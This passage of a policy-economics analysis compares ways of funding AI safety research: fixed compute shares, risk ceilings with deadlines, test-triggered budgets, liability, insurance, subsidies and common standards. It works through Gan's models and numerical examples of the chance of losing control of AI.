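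In the paper on allocating frontier compute, Gan calculates what a larger safety share might achieve. The main numbers come from an AI Futures Project scenario, in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months. At full speed, there is a 75% probability that humans permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40%, and infers from this how productive safety research is. Compute doubles every six months. A company normally uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and safety knowledge grows in proportion to

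½ + ½ · √(safety share / 5%)

Half of the company's learning comes from models already in use and needs no dedicated compute, so tripling the safety share to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

The plans in the table take the extra safety compute from customers and do not delay any model. Under each plan, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months.

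| Plan | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Two stages | 26% for about 12 months, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51% |

In Gan's model, safety compute does more good when the company uses it early. Customers also lose less then, because the company has less compute at first and its models are less useful. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan lowers it to 14%. These figures are scenarios, not estimates.

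Gan also compares a constant share chosen before knowing how safety research works with the best share chosen with full knowledge. The calculation covers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable. In the ten where safety research doesn't make models more capable, the share chosen in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best share would.

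If safety work does advance capability, the loss can reach 5.9 points under the same 11.5% limit. Better models then arrive sooner, so the plan burdens customers less than expected, and a regulator who had known this would have used the difference for more safety work. Learning in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate the 5.9-point loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

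This result is weaker evidence against waiting than it seems. Gan's regulator uses all the compute that the limit on lost services allows and gains nothing by using less, whereas waiting was valuable in the earlier two-year example because a company that learned the danger was mild could keep its 100. Gan's calculation also holds the underlying danger fixed and mainly varies how well safety research reduces it. It shows that a regulator who has already decided how much customers should give up can choose a share early, but not that a company should commit the money before it knows how serious the danger is. Even when committing early loses little, the risk can be high. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the same constant share leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

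It is sometimes better to take the extra compute for safety from capability research than from customers. Slowing research hurts customers more if they could use the chips it would free once finished. It does less harm if research already takes a large share of compute, because giving some up then causes little delay. In Gan's calculations, a company should take the extra compute from research once research uses more than 64% of the total. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so the research share may be lower.

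A regulator would also have to check how a company uses its chips. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% figure relies on approximate labels. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but sets no minimum compute for safety research.

### Risk ceilings and deadlines

A risk ceiling limits the danger rather than fixing the amount spent on safety. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. A government may also want a deadline, because a long delay could let a foreign rival take the lead. Whether it can promise both the ceiling and the deadline depends on how productive safety research is.

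In Gan's model, the monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of a catastrophe that month, is

hazard = (h + k · pace) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each step towards a stronger one, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry 57 times the hazard the ceiling allows, so S must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even if a company used all its compute for safety, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of the normal 18-month schedule and a permitted delay of 12 months.

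| Productivity of safety research compared with the main scenario | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Possible within 30 months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 17 months | Perhaps |
| 69% | 25 months | Perhaps |
| 50% | 34 months | No |
| 25% | 69 months | No |

The first two rows include "perhaps" because a company that used all its compute for safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore describes a plan in which the company uses all its compute for safety only for the first year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the normal development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan meets the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario, and at exactly 69% it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

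However, customers get no service for 30 months, and a company that depends on its revenue could hardly survive that. If the government knew that safety research was as productive as in the main scenario, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value of five years of services, instead of 13%.

Gan compares the choice between fixing compute and fixing risk to Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), about whether a government should tax pollution or limit it. A tax fixes what a company pays for each ton and leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. In Weitzman's analysis, the advantage of the tax is

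σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2 · C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost of cleaning up, B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit (a negative number) and C″ is the slope of the marginal cost. Suppose each extra unit of clean-up is worth 3 less than the last and costs 1 more. Then B″ + C″ is −2, and the limit is better. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice matter more but never changes which rule is better.

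Committing a fixed share of compute to safety settles when models arrive but leaves their danger uncertain, while a ceiling on their danger leaves the timing uncertain. By analogy with Weitzman, the ceiling is better if a small shortfall in protection would greatly increase the harm, and the fixed share is better if a slightly longer delay would be ruinous.

The two rules also have different effects when safety research proves less productive than a company hoped. A ceiling requires the company to do more safety research before it can build a stronger model, while a fixed share leaves its safety budget unchanged. A company bound by neither rule might cut the budget. However, a ceiling works only if assessors can measure the danger, and their estimates may differ widely.

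### Budgets that respond to test results

A company can also promise to act when a test gives an alarming result. It can then avoid spending on dangers that never appear, and its managers can't respond to the alarm by waiting for one more test. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a specified dangerous capability before the company had the matching safeguards.

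In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor gave the reason in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Outsiders can learn from these what the company intends, but the company remains free to change its mind.

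The case for the change is that a company achieves much less by stopping alone than companies achieve by stopping together, as in Gan's model of three racing companies. A company that falls behind may also lose the revenue and influence it needs for later safety work.

The case against the new policy is that it no longer requires a pause when a rival is close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, titled its 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

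Anthropic delayed a training run that November, so a company can pause without having promised to. But without a promise, a rival willing to hold back if Anthropic does must now guess whether Anthropic will, and an employee who thinks the company should stop can no longer point to a rule.

A trigger is reliable only if its test is accurate. If a dangerous model passes, the promised spending never starts, while a false alarm may stop a harmless project. Companies can reduce both errors by using several kinds of evidence, but managers then have to judge how to combine them, which restores some of the discretion the promise was meant to remove.

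### Liability, insurance, subsidies and common rules

Governments can change a company's incentives without setting its safety budget. The table shows which of the earlier problems each remedy addresses and its drawbacks if the danger turns out to be mild.

| Remedy | Harm the company could never pay for | Scarce cash | Rivalry | Cost if the danger is mild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | No help beyond the company's assets | No help | Some help, if rivals face it too | Low |
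| Compulsory insurance | Helps up to the limit of the cover | Premiums use up cash | Some help, if rivals must buy it too | Premiums |
| Subsidy for safety work | Helps only if very large | Helps | Little help | Public money |
| Common minimum standard | Helps | Compliance uses up cash | Helps | Lower profits, slower adoption |

A subsidy can fix a shortage of cash cheaply. In the earlier example, a company rejected a $4 billion safety programme that it valued at $4.4 billion, because outside finance would raise the cost to $4.6 billion. A subsidy of $200 million would lower that cost to just under $4.4 billion, and the company would go ahead. A government loan on ordinary terms would also work.

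Correcting for limited liability with a subsidy is much more expensive. The company facing harm of $5 billion or $455 billion valued a safety measure at $14.5 million, although it was worth $50 million to society as a whole. A subsidy would have to cover 71% of the cost for the company to spend as much as it would if it counted all the harm. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would also make capability research more expensive.

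Compulsory insurance is a direct response to limited liability, but its effect depends on its design. Trout argues that a broad requirement with low coverage limits would achieve little, because companies already lose customers and face ordinary lawsuits over small product accidents. He would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also bar them from insuring through their own subsidiaries, because the risk would then stay within the company.

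Insurers in other industries have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. Through a mutual insurer, AI developers could share the cost of safety research that benefits them all. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, so Trout expects insurance to reduce harm only where the insurer's monitoring and conditions outweigh that effect.

Common rules are the most direct remedy for rivalry. In the earlier example with two companies, where the harm was either 120 or 40, both released their models although both would have been better off waiting. A fine of more than 20 for an early release would make waiting the better choice for each company if it trusted the other to wait. A fine of more than 50 would make waiting better whatever the other did.

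That fine would be a mistake if the harm were either 90 or 70. Waiting would then be worth 10 to each company and releasing now would be worth 20, so the fine would leave each company 10 worse off. A rule that forces companies to wait is therefore worth more when the possible harm is very uncertain and waiting will show how large it is.

Regulators can set a minimum safety standard without knowing what companies expect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that such a standard raises safety spending, whether it applies to the company that provides the AI model or to the businesses that use it. A strict standard also lowers profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could reduce safety spending, but that doesn't happen in the newer paper's model, which includes competition between the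 businesses. The newer model leaves out catastrophic risks.

A minimum safety share can also leave rivals racing with the rest of their compute. The AI Futures Project's proposal avoids this by also reserving 70% of compute for customers, so capability research can't expand to use everything left after safety research.

### A fixed share or a triggered budget

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research for two years. A danger is equally likely to be serious or mild. If it is serious, each dollar spent on safety in the first year prevents $3 of harm, because early work protects more models, and each dollar spent in the second year prevents $2. If it is mild, each dollar prevents 25 cents of harm in either year. A test at the end of the first year may miss a serious danger but never gives a false alarm.

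With a fixed share of 10%, the company spends $100 million on safety each year. With a triggered budget, it spends $40 million in the first year, then $160 million in the second if the test raises an alarm and $40 million if it does not. Under a third plan, it spends $100 million in the first year and bases the second year's budget on the test result. The table shows the harm each plan prevents, minus its cost.

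| Plan | Serious danger, alarm | Serious danger, no alarm | Mild danger | Average if the test never fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed share | $300 million | $300 million | −$150 million | $75 million |
| Triggered budget | $240 million | $120 million | −$60 million | $90 million |
| Combined | $360 million | $240 million | −$105 million | $128 million |

The triggered budget is better than the fixed share if the test is perfect, mainly because it wastes less when the danger is mild. The fixed share is better if a serious danger triggers the extra spending less than 75% of the time. For example, the test might catch 90% of serious dangers, but a company under pressure from a rival might act on only 80% of the alarms, so the extra spending would happen only 72% of the time.

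Delay can have the same effect. If the company can't hire specialists fast enough and spends only $100 million in the second year after an alarm, the triggered budget's average falls to $60 million, even with a perfect test.

The combined plan does better than the triggered budget no matter how often the test fails, because a dollar of first-year safety work prevents about $1.63 of harm on average. It also does better than the fixed share as long as a serious danger leads to the extra spending more than one time in eight.
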